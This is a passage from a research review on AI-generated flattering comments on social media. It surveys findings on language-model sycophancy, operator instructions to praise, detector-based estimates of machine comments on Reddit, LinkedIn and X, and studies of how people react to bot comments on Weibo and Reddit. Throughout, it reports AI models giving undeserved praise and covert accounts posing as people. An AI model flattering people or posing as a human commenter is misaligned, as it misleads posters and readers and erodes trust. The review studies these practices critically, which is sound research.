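| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were less sycophantic through the API than on the chat page. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API because it cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of pairs there, compared with 43.0% on the chat page. Klem and Peters suspect that the companies' own instructions make the chat pages warmer, but their experiment could not isolate the cause.

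A tool that uses the API may therefore start from a somewhat less agreeable model than the one people know from the chat page, though the API rates are still high, at 45% to 68%. The difference may not extend to open praise. In an earlier comparison described by Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy in long conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored almost the same in both. Kirgis and colleagues did not report whether the GPT-4o difference was statistically significant.

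### From the user to the poster

All these studies measured how models respond to their own users, but a comment praises a third party. Under Li and colleagues' proposed rule, even undeserved praise of this kind may not count as sycophancy, because an operator who pastes in a stranger's essay and asks for a reply has expressed no opinion for the model to move toward.

The flattery could still come from the same training. A model that has learned to be warm toward whoever is speaking may be just as warm toward the author of a pasted post. The flattery would then be the model's default tone, which needs no request from the operator. Alternatively, the operator may have told the model to praise.

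Some evidence suggests that models are less sycophantic when the opinion in a prompt is not the user's own. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared prompts in which the user states an opinion ("I believe") with prompts that attribute it to others ("they believe"). All seven models were more sycophantic in response to the first-person version, by 13.6% on average.

Cheng and colleagues found much the same when they rewrote ELEPHANT's prompts in the third person. On the posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, GPT-4o's validation score fell from 76 to 32 points above the human level. On the general requests for advice, it fell only from 56 to 45 points above. Qwen and DeepSeek sometimes still addressed "you", although the prompt no longer had a first-person speaker.

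Neither experiment had the model write *to* the third party, as a commenting tool does. Politeness toward someone who will read the reply could restore some of the lost warmth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists a related form of sycophancy, hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. The list shows that researchers recognize the behavior, but not how common it is.

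The way a tool arranges its prompt probably matters as well. If the tool puts "write a reply" in the background instructions and sends the post as the user's message, the model has little to distinguish the poster's "I" from the user's. ELEPHANT's Reddit prompts were very close to this. If the tool instead sends "Here is a post by someone else. Draft a comment for me," the third-person results are a better guide to how the model will respond. Tool makers rarely publish their prompts, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement is more common.

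Language models can pick up a default tone from the human-written text they learn from, even without preference training. People often open a comment with a compliment, so a model writing a LinkedIn comment may do the same.

The evidence that instructions make chatbots more agreeable is more direct. Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant discuss some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant from 62% to 77%. That 15-point increase was larger than the ordinary chatbot's 12-point lean from an even split. In their survey, none of the 102 models was as sycophantic without the instruction as the two that had it. On this evidence, an operator's instructions can affect sycophancy more than the choice of model does.

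Instructions can also make a model address people other than the user in a chosen tone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) assigned models one of several personalities, most of them sycophantic in some way, then described a situation and had the model speak directly to the people in it. The control personality was instructed not to offer "unearned validation". An operator could write a persona for a commenting account in the same way, and the Substack account described earlier appears to have had one.

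A model's default tone and an instruction to praise can produce the same comment, so separating the two causes takes an experiment. A researcher could give one model a set of posts, some good and some with an obvious flaw, and request replies in three ways: with no mention of tone, with an instruction to praise, and with an instruction to criticize. Human comments on the same posts would provide the baseline. If the default tone is responsible, the replies written without a tone instruction should be warmer than the human ones, and the flawed posts should get nearly as much praise as the good ones. If those replies resemble the human comments and only the instruction to praise makes them effusive, the instruction is responsible.

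Running the test on several models would add a further check. A default tone should vary between models, and the models that flatter their own users most should also praise strangers most. When the prompt firmly instructs them to praise, the differences between models should shrink. Including a version of each model from before preference training would show whether that training causes the warmth or whether the model had already learned it from human comments.

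Evidence from real accounts is harder to interpret. The clearest evidence would be the prompts, which the company supplying the model can sometimes see, as OpenAI could with the fake dating agency. Without the prompts, a change in a popular model might help. If its developer made it noticeably warmer, unrelated accounts that use it should become warmer at about the same time, but accounts with strict instructions should change less.

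The frequency of praise is a weaker clue. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% to 32% of responses overall. The highest rate was about two-thirds, for one model on moral reasoning. An account that gushes over every post, whatever the subject, exceeds these rates, which suggests that the model was instructed to praise. But the measure was developed on conversations with users, and an account could also praise every post because its operator selected the posts it commented on or deleted drafts that contained criticism.

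An operator can instruct a model to be hostile as easily as to give praise, and the disagreement bots that Willison documented had an instruction of that kind. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating and less indirect, the responses became less affirming than human ones, even where affirmation was appropriate. When the instruction included "when it is appropriate to do so", the models still tended to apply it to nearly every prompt or to hardly any. An operator who asks for a critical commenter may therefore get one that finds fault with everything, with criticism that depends as little on the post's content as flattery does.

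## How common and how warm machine comments are

Detection software can estimate whether a machine wrote a comment, and a text classifier can score the praise in it, but the operator's aim is seldom clear from the text. The available figures therefore cover machine comments made for any purpose. They leave out short comments because the detection software is unreliable on them.

### Reddit

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the first estimates of how common machine comments are. Its detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments as machine-generated for most of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, and 2.45% by July 2024.

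Some of these were mistakes, since the detector also flagged 1.70% of a set of Reddit texts by people. False positives matter a great deal when machine text is rare. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine comments and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, the true share of machine comments is

(flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

If the detector catches 98% of machine comments, about its accuracy in tests, the estimate falls from 2.45% to 0.8%. The same calculation gives a share slightly below zero for early 2022, so the false-positive rate on these comments was probably a little under 1.70%. If everything flagged in early 2022 was a mistake, the share for July 2024 is 1.2%. Both estimates from this detector put the machine-written share of Reddit comments at about one in a hundred.

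The same detector flagged far more text as machine-generated on other sites. On Medium, a blogging site, the flagged share of articles rose from 1.77% to 37.03% by October 2024. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, the flagged share of answers peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by the autumn of 2024.

Reddit's average is low, but its communities differ widely. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments posted between January 2022 and December 2024 in 51 large subreddits, Reddit's name for its communities. They kept the 9.03 million comments that had at least 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 190 English words. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher.

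Even so, machine comments reached 8.46% of the total on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 7.69% on r/malefashionadvice that July. On r/politics they never exceeded 1.28%, and r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very few. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate. La Cava and colleagues take this as a sign that the true share is higher, but a lower threshold also produces more false positives.

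All the flagged comments came from about 2% of active users, who typically had only 10% to 40% of their comments flagged. A detector should flag a larger share of a fully automated account's comments, so many of these users may have been people who sometimes used a chatbot. But a strict threshold misses machine comments, which would make automated accounts look partly human.

The detector may miss more text from newer models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, had four models reply to real Reddit posts and ran the same detector on the replies. It rated a GPT-4o reply as more machine-like than a human comment 79% of the time. For the other three models the rate was 55% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Their test included texts as short as 200 characters, while La Cava and colleagues' longer comments gave the detector more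 text to judge. The other three models also came out at the very end of the period La Cava and colleagues studied or after it, so the weakness mostly affects later estimates.

Ibrahim and Zaki also compared comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25, adding a second detector that was better at recognizing the replies. Machine text had not increased faster in advice communities such as r/legaladvice than in hobby communities such as r/knitting. This comparison would not show an equal rise in both.

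The most recent figures for Reddit come from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that the company analyzed about a million posts and comments that users of its browser extension had scrolled past in the spring and early summer of 2026. Pangram excluded anything under 50 words. It classed 98.1% of Reddit replies as human and 11.6% of top-level posts as AI-written.

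The remaining 1.9% could include false positives. Pangram puts its false-positive rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. If that is right, nearly all of the 1.9% is machine-generated, but almost none of it would be if the rate were 1.70%, as it was for Sun and colleagues' detector.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company's figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. The figures could also be too high, if people install the detector because they see a lot of AI text in their feeds.

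### LinkedIn and X

Pangram's rates for LinkedIn are much higher. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reproduces the company's table of how much text was fully AI-generated:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

These rates don't separate comments from posts, but PPC Land reports other numbers that give a rough figure for LinkedIn comments. Pangram flagged 13.8% of everything it scanned. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the scanned items and 62% of the flagged ones, so about 26% of LinkedIn items were flagged. Posts there were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated. The rate for comments would then be between 19% and 26%, depending on how many of the items were comments. It may be higher, since the table's rates for LinkedIn are all above 26%. Comments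 were slightly more likely to be AI-generated than posts of the same length.

The academic study *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) got a lower figure for LinkedIn posts, using an open model that Pangram had helped to develop. The model put 23.16% of 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in its most machine-like class. It also put 6.56% of posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in that class. Correcting for those false positives lowers the recent share to about 18%, or somewhat more if the model misses some machine text. The open model is not the one Pangram sells, but its error rate is a reason for caution about the one-in-10,000 figure.

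Similar corrections matter when estimating how much AI-generated text is on the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026. For the years before commercial language models, the detector's uncorrected estimate was substantially higher than the corrected one.

LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated "slop" comment attempts every day, according to its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article's headline gives the figure as billions of comment attempts in a few months, but Srinivasan used "billions" for other kinds of automation. At 500,000 a day, LinkedIn would block 30 million in two months. He did not say how many comments got through, which is what a poster would notice.

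Pangram gives an overall rate of 10.0% for X but no separate rate for replies, although X's head of product complained about replies. Because of the 50-word minimum, the figure also mostly describes longer posts by paying subscribers. Ordinary posts on X are limited to 280 characters, which is usually fewer than 50 words.

The same minimum excludes many flattering machine comments. "Great post!" has two words, and a compliment followed by a restated detail and a question can fit in 40 words. La Cava and colleagues' minimum was several times higher. If operators prefer short comments because they look natural and cost less, all these estimates could understate how common machine-generated flattery is, and they don't show by how much.

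### Admiration and support

La Cava and colleagues also measured tone, using classifiers trained on Reddit comments that rate each sentence from 0 to 1 for several social signals. "Status" means expressing appreciation, gratitude or admiration for someone, and "support" means offering emotional or practical help. "Similarity" covers shared interests and outlooks.

The researchers rated each comment on each signal by its highest-scoring sentence. A comment counted as expressing a signal if its rating was in the top 15% for that signal. One admiring line in a 300-word answer could therefore be enough, which suits flattery because the compliment often takes up only the first line. Longer comments have more chances to contain a high-scoring sentence, so the researchers adjusted for length. Comments below the cutoff scored 0. Comments above it scored 1 if they were of average length, up to 2 if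 they were shorter and closer to 0 if they were longer.

| Type of community | Machine comments scored higher on | Human comments scored higher on |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | status, support | knowledge, similarity |
| Social support | status, support | knowledge, similarity |
| Discussion | status, knowledge | support, conflict, similarity |
| Identity | status | knowledge, fun, conflict, similarity |
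| Chit-chat | status, support | knowledge, similarity |

Machine comments scored higher than human comments on status in all five types of community, but not always on support. In discussion communities such as r/changemyview and r/politics, human comments were more supportive, perhaps because people there back others on their own side.

Human comments scored higher on similarity everywhere. Similarity is the study's closest measure of agreement, but a rough one, because it also picks up people comparing a poster's experience with their own. On this evidence, machine comments expressed more admiration for people than human comments did, but not more common ground with them.

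However, once a comment passes the cutoff, its score depends only on its length. The charts leave out comments that scored zero. If the statistical tests did too, they compared only the lengths of admiring comments, and the status result would mean only that the machine's admiring comments were relatively short. That would be odd, because machine comments were longer on average in every type of community. If the tests included the zeros, the result does reflect how often comments expressed admiration, although length still affects it.

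The classifier also doesn't measure whether the praise was deserved. A machine comment that thanks someone for an interesting question and then answers it in 300 words may just be a pasted chatbot reply with its usual courtesies. The length filter also excludes many short human comments that simply offer thanks or congratulations, and including them could narrow or close the gap in warmth.

Machine-written posts seem to be less admiring than machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues found fewer status signals in the posts, especially in discussion communities, and suggest that this is because there is nobody in particular to appreciate in a post. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that an author's more AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts. Positive wording isn't the same as admiration for a person, but both results fit the idea that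 machine-written text is warmer when it replies to someone.

### Votes on machine comments

La Cava and colleagues then asked whether readers voted differently on machine comments. They compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of machine and human comments from the same subreddit and month, wherever there were at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments and counted the difference as significant if more than half of the samples showed a difference.

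Of the 102 comparisons, 76 showed no reliable difference, and machine comments did better in 25 of the other 26. Chance alone would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% level, and they wouldn't nearly all point the same way. The pattern is therefore probably not due to chance, though the cause may not be a preference for machine text.

The paper's breakdown by subreddit accounts for only 24 of the 26 cases, 23 of them favorable. Seven of those come from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, a period that begins more than seven months before ChatGPT's release. When the researchers read the early flagged comments there, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attributed to older text generators. A detector that looks for predictable wording would have trouble telling such text from teenagers pasting the same joke repeatedly. If these comments were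 false positives, the votes on them are not evidence about language models, and the subreddit's high rates of machine text and its status scores are doubtful too.

Without r/teenagers, 16 favorable cases remain in the breakdown, and ten of them come from r/relationship_advice, where people ask for advice about personal problems. The average effect there was 0.28, which is sizable. It means that if one picked a machine comment and a human comment at random, the machine comment would be 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower one.

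Comparing comments from the same subreddit and month also leaves many differences uncontrolled, including how many people read each thread. A comment in a widely read thread can get more votes than a better one in a thread few people open. If people used chatbots mostly to answer popular posts, machine comments would get more votes than human ones even if they were no better.

*@GrokSet* (2026) shows this problem in data on Grok, a disclosed bot that replies to people on X. In a simple comparison, Grok's replies got about as many likes as human ones. After adjusting for how active each thread was, they drew 37.5% fewer direct replies. Because likes and replies are different reactions, the two results don't show how large the correction should be for Reddit votes. People may also be less inclined to answer an account they know is a bot.

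Machine-written posts didn't share the advantage. La Cava and colleagues found 14 significant differences for posts. Machine text did worse in eight, including four on r/CryptoCurrency, and better in six, all on r/AITAH and r/offmychest. Sun and colleagues found that Medium articles flagged as machine-written received fewer likes and comments than other articles, even among authors with similar numbers of followers.

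La Cava and colleagues did not test whether the extra votes went to the admiring machine comments. Machine comments were also longer, and a long, orderly answer on an advice forum may get votes without any compliment.

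## Whether automated praise wins a response

An operator who praises a post often wants the poster to reply, follow an account or click a link. Psychologists tested whether insincere praise works on its target long before language models could write it. More recent studies have measured how people on Weibo and Reddit respond to bots that comment on their posts or send them compliments.

### The person praised

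In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer. The computer gave one group sincere praise, another flattery and a third generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still reported a better mood and a better performance than the generic-feedback group, and they thought more highly of the computer. Their answers resembled those of the sincere-praise group.

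These compliments did not depend on merit, so they were flattery in the strict sense. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise, so it can't show that the two work equally well. The computer also had nothing to gain, whereas a poster may suspect that a stranger wants something.

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. An operator who comments on other people's posts hoping they will return the favor relies on the same tendency. But the computer had given people real help, and a compliment may not make them feel as obliged.

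Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested praise that people had good reason to distrust. According to their university, HKUST (2010) in Hong Kong, they showed participants a department store's leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense. Participants who had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store gave far better ratings than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta argue that a compliment immediately makes people feel good, and that this feeling persists even after they think about the motive and judge the flatterer more critically.

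In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Reading about the store's high prices or limited range lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their gut reaction.

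A poster might therefore dismiss a comment as spam and still feel slightly warmer toward the account a few days later. This would help an operator who wants a follower or future customer more than one who wants a reply, because people usually answer a comment soon after reading it, while they are still suspicious. The participants had only two stores to keep apart, whereas a poster would have to remember which of several commenters had paid the compliment.

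Self-doubt seems to make people more receptive to flattery. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the leaflet had a stronger effect on the gut reactions of participants who had just written about a trait they wanted to change than on those of participants who had written about a trait they valued. If this carries over to comments, a new writer on Substack or AO3 is an easier target than an established one.

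### Onlookers

A public comment also reaches people it does not praise. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, draw on Vonk (2002) to explain why these observers react differently from the person being flattered. People tend to like those who flatter them because they want to believe good things about themselves. Observers do not get that pleasure, so they are quicker to suspect a selfish motive.

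In experiments with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues studied how observers judge people who accept flattery. When a leader granted a flatterer a favor, observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they thought the leader less competent. Readers might judge a blogger who warmly thanks an obvious bot in a similar way. But they have less reason to mind, because a thank-you doesn't harm them, while a favor at work can disadvantage a colleague.

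Observers can resent even praise that seems sincere. In four later experiments, summarized by HKUST (2016), Chan and Sengupta had participants witness a salesperson complimenting another customer's dress sense. The participants' gut reaction to the salesperson was negative, especially if the other customer was similar to them, and the researchers attributed this to envy. Participants who had time to think did not show the same dislike. They were also more willing to buy expensive, stylish jeans, particularly after a delay.

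Many readers of a LinkedIn post are in the same line of work as the poster, so envy could be common there. But compliments in comments are frequent, and someone scrolling past one may not compare themselves with the poster.

The tone of the flattery matters too. For Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people over three studies each read a conversation between a chatbot and its user, then rated the chatbot. These raters were onlookers, not the people the chatbot was addressing. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups:

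- Uncritical agreement, which includes supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- Obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery and seeming eager to please.
- Excitement, which means enthusiasm about the conversation and about talking to the user.

The table shows how strongly each group of items correlated with other opinions of the chatbot. The two numbers come from the second and third studies, which had 291 and 295 participants. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means none.

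| | Trust | Social attraction | Intention to use | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Raters liked and trusted chatbots that seemed excited, but those that seemed obsequious put them off. Agreement made a chatbot seem more empathetic but was barely related to how much raters trusted or liked it.

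The wording of the items explains part of this pattern. A rater who calls flattery "excessive" has already disapproved of it, so a negative correlation with trust is unsurprising. Excitement may have little to do with flattery. In the second study, chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored 1.65 points higher on obsequiousness, on a five-point scale, than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, but only 0.42 points higher on excitement. People may enjoy a lively conversation whether or not it flatters them. Someone who liked a chatbot for other reasons may also have rated it more generously on everything.

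Even so, the results suggest that an operator would do better with a comment that expresses interest in the subject than with one that effusively praises the poster. If Vonk's distinction holds for chatbots, the person being praised may be more forgiving than these raters were.

### Weibo's comment bot

Weibo's disclosed bot, CommentRobot, let researchers study automated comments on a large scale. It has its own account, and users can summon it by tagging it with an @ sign. It answers only about 40% of the time because it is handling other requests, according to Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025).

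*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) examined what happened to posts after the bot commented on them. The study covered more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Posts with a bot comment drew 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Users' posts averaged about three comments and nine likes around that time, so the increase was roughly one like and somewhat less than one comment per post.

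The main analysis covered only posts in which a user summoned the bot for the first time, and compared those the bot answered with those it didn't answer. A simple comparison with other Weibo posts would have been misleading, because people who call on a bot may differ from those who don't. The researchers also adjusted for the user's following and past activity, the content of the post, and the date and hour.

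The bot did not choose its posts at random, though. It was 26 to 37 percentage points more likely to answer someone who just asked for a comment than someone who asked a question or described their feelings. It could also have picked posts that were already doing well. To rule this out, the researchers looked at posts where the bot was the first to comment, and found nearly the same gains. Weibo doesn't show when each like arrived, so for likes they used posts the bot had reached within 30 seconds, before many people could have seen them. The gain in likes was still about 10%.

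In a further comparison between posts by the same user, which removes any fixed differences between people, the bot's comment was associated with about 34% more comments and 15% more likes. This comparison uses people who summoned the bot repeatedly, so it may reflect the bot's most enthusiastic users.

Another check used the bot's limited capacity. The more people summoned it within the same minute or so, the less likely it was to answer any one of them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their posts. This variation is nearly random, but the resulting estimates are far too large. They imply that a bot comment multiplies likes by about fifty and comments by about seventeen. At most, they support the claim that a bot comment increases both.

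The estimate for comments is more dependable than the one for likes. When the researchers modeled the raw counts instead of their logarithms, the gain in comments was 29%, close to the main estimate, but the gain in likes rose to about 160%. A few extremely popular posts could cause such a difference.

Finally, the researchers ran an experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Participants saw a post with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment, and said how likely they were to like it or comment on it. Gies College of Business reports that human and bot comments increased this likelihood about equally compared with no comment. Saying you would comment is easier than writing a comment, but the result suggests that a post benefits from having any decent comment under it, so the 23% can't be attributed to flattery.

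Participants who were inclined to engage with the bot's comment cited its relevance as a reason more often than its warmth or opinions. For a post about someone's feelings, 49 of the 54 informative answers about liking the comment cited relevance and 33 cited social cues such as comfort. For a post asking for an opinion, 60 of 65 cited relevance and 22 cited social cues.

CommentRobot's comments were often warm. It wrote "Keep it up! I will pray for you" to a user who was nervous about an exam. In a sample of 400 exchanges that the researchers labeled by hand, 163 of the bot's comments offered emotional support. That category includes comfort and sympathy as well as encouragement, so outright praise must have been rarer.

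The bot could also be unpleasant. Revel Cheng's *Victims of Weibo's 'offensive' and 'terrifying' chatbot form coalition* reports that users complained of offensive comments and formed a "Robert Victims Coalition", named after the bot's nickname, with about 110,000 people protesting. The study's averages cover everything the bot wrote, including rude comments.

The bot's fame may have mattered more than its politeness. People who summon a well-known bot are inviting others to watch its reply as entertainment, whereas a flattering comment from a stranger is uninvited. The study's closest case to an uninvited comment is a separate set of 34,097 posts that used the bot's name without the @ sign. The bot commented on 1,283 of them, and those posts drew roughly 50% more comments. But most posts of this kind were about the bot, so its unexpected appearance would itself have attracted attention.

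People who received the bot's comments did not become more active on Weibo overall. According to *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, the comments mainly encouraged them to write more posts involving the bot. This was disappointing for a platform that hoped to turn quiet users into regular writers.

### Awards and compliments on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the praise Reddit users received. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave out awards worth a dollar each. Awards are badges that users pay to give and that appear below a post or comment. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities and randomly assigned each one to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 in each.

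One group received nothing. The others received an award and a short private message, either from an account that looked like an ordinary person's or from one labelled "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each account used four versions of the message. Three praised the recipient for "clear reasoning and logic", "emotional tone and empathy" or "moral intuition and integrity", and the fourth said that the post had won a lottery. Every version ended with "Keep it up!"

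The researchers assigned the compliments at random, so a user could be praised for clear reasoning even if the post was muddled. This was flattery in the sense that the praise did not depend on merit, although the researchers had excluded very short posts and any with downvotes. The human-looking account was also close to a covert bot, since it sent stock messages to posts that software had selected.

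The compliments did not make people more active. In the 12 hours after the award, none of the eight groups wrote significantly more posts and comments, or more words, than the group that received nothing.

Many recipients replied privately, and their replies were usually grateful and friendly. They replied more often to the human-looking account than to the bot. Among people contacted by the human-looking account, those praised for their logic (*p* = 0.003) or morals (*p* = 0.038) replied more often than those who had won the lottery. The result for empathy was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05 (*p* = 0.063). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of message had no effect.

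Some of these results are fragile. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected p-values. With the planned correction applied to these three comparisons alone, only the p-value for logic stays below 0.05.

The lottery message is also an awkward baseline. It told people that their award meant nothing, and nobody received an award without an explanation. People who were praised may therefore have replied more only because the lottery message discouraged the others.

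The same problem affects two more surprising findings. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote less afterward, and in a less positive tone, than the control group, which received nothing. Users whom the human-looking account praised for their morals got more votes on what they wrote next. The study's charts compare eight groups with the control group on nine outcomes, which makes 72 comparisons. At the usual cutoff, luck alone would produce between three and four significant results, and there were four. The comparisons overlap, so this estimate is approximate, but it gives little reason to believe either effect is real.

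Oda and colleagues also found that, among people who replied to the human-looking account, those who had received the compliment about morals contributed more than the control group. But someone who answers a message is evidently using Reddit at the time, so they would be more likely than the average user to post even without the compliment.

### Why an earlier award experiment succeeded

Burtch, He and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, got a different result from a similar design. Over two months, they anonymously gave Reddit's Gold award to posts by 905 users. Recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, and their new posts resembled the ones that had won the award. The effects were strongest among newer members.

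That last finding makes the later result harder to explain, because Oda and colleagues chose inexperienced users, who should have responded most. Sample size may be one reason. The earlier experiment had about three times as many people per group, so its estimates would have been roughly 1.7 times as precise, other things being equal. A modest effect could have been detectable in 2022 but not in the later experiment. Oda and colleagues also tested only the first 12 hours, and a recipient who posts once or twice a week might not have returned by then.

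The awards also differed between the experiments. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) explains that Gold used to include a subscription to Reddit's paid service. Reddit withdrew its awards in September 2023 and brought back a different version in May 2024. Users who disliked the change may value the new awards less. Halfway through the later experiment, Reddit also changed how it notified recipients.

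The most interesting difference for flattery is the message. An anonymous award could come from anyone in the community, so the recipient may take it as a sign that people there like this kind of post, whereas a signed award with a compliment comes from one stranger. Oda and colleagues suggest that recipients may have read the signed award as an invitation to chat, which would explain why they replied to the sender but did not post more. The researchers also speculate that people have become more cynical as bots have spread.

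Telling these explanations apart would require testing anonymous and signed awards side by side on today's Reddit. If only the anonymous awards increased posting, the signature and message would probably explain the failure. If neither kind did, the change in Reddit or its users would be a better explanation.

Lambert and colleagues give a hint of how large an effect to expect. In data covering 11 million Reddit posts over four months, they matched users who had received strong positive feedback with similar users who hadn't. Users with highly upvoted posts then posted about 2% more often per day. An experiment with about 270 people per group has little chance of detecting a change that small. A single automated compliment may well have an even weaker effect, since upvotes come from many people at once.

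### Replies in an influencer's name

On Weibo, some prominent users can have an AI agent answer comments under their posts. The replies appear under the influencer's name with an "AI Agent" tag. In one example from *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026), an influencer posted about a carrot juice and a follower commented that they liked the tomato flavor. The agent replied, "Wow, the tomato flavor is great, too!" and suggested trying something different next time.

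Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, studied 225 influencers who turned on the AI reply agent in the summer of 2024. They compared commenters who received an AI reply with commenters on the same posts who received none. Those who received a reply commented more on the influencer's later posts, including sponsored ones. The marketing newsletter Science Says, in *Use AI bots to reply to followers*, reports the increase as 41% for comments and 43% for reposts.

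A reply from the agent led people to comment on about 0.11 more posts per day for around two weeks, which comes to one or two extra comments per reply. That is a good result for an influencer, since the replies take no effort, especially as the agent answered only about 5% of comments.

Selection seems less of a problem here than with CommentRobot. The researchers found that a person's follower count and past activity, and a comment's length and negative tone, did not predict who got a reply from the agent. The agent could still have favored some quality they did not measure.

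However, the effect may not last as the feature spreads. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 91 influencers who adopted the agent in early 2025, the gain was only about 0.016 posts per day, less than a sixth of the original. Those influencers' followers may have already commented less, which would exaggerate the drop. Novelty for the individual follower doesn't fully explain the effect, since a second AI reply at least two weeks after the first was still associated with more commenting.

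The agent worked best when its reply was relevant, prompt and similar in style to the influencer's own posts, and when few other people got one. Yang Gao, one of the researchers, told Levitt that replying to everyone makes an influencer look "too desperate", but that an instant reply reveals that a machine wrote it. The AI replies had no clear effect if the influencer had already personally answered someone under the post. Followers apparently treated an AI reply as a small share of the influencer's attention, even though 83% of 300 people in a separate survey understood that the AI had written such a reply with little or no involvement from the influencer.

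The follower already likes the influencer and started the exchange. The recipient of a flattering machine comment has usually never heard of the account that left it, so the comment doesn't offer the same kind of attention. Science Says guesses that using AI to comment on other people's accounts "likely backfires", but it has no data on this. The influencer study also didn't compare AI replies with replies that influencers wrote themselves, so it shows only that an AI reply is better than none.

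### Gains for the operator, the poster and the thread

The best evidence of a gain for the operator comes from accounts that people already follow and that label their AI replies. Covert operators want other things, such as new followers, clicks or sales, which none of these studies counted. The closest substitute is the thank-you messages on Reddit. Such messages do little for someone trying to build an audience, but the fake illustrators on AO3 need a private reply before they can ask for money.

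Posters can enjoy even empty praise, and a bot's comment can bring a few more people to the post. But neither the Weibo bot nor the Reddit compliments got people to post more in general. The thread does gain some conversation between people. Mikhail Lysyakov, one of the CommentRobot researchers, told INFORMS that people often responded to other users who had joined the discussion, not to the bot. That doesn't show whether such conversation stays worthwhile when many of the comments are automated.

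None of these studies isolates the effect of covert, public flattery. CommentRobot and the influencers' agents commented publicly, but their automation was disclosed and nobody varied how much they praised. The Reddit experiment varied the praise and hid the automation, but only the recipient could read the message. To isolate the effect, a study would need to have undisclosed automated accounts leave the same relevant comment under similar posts, add a compliment in half of the cases, and count the replies, follows and votes that each version receives.

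Such an experiment would be hard to justify because it would deceive the posters and everyone else reading the thread. Oda and colleagues worried that they had used mild deception without their participants' consent, and decided that collecting more data would be unethical because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. Reddit also shadow-banned two of their human-looking accounts about six months into their experiment, hiding the accounts' activity from other users. An operator risks the same ban but doesn't need an ethics committee's approval, and could run this test on thousands of posts without publishing the results.

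## What false agreement does to discussion and trust

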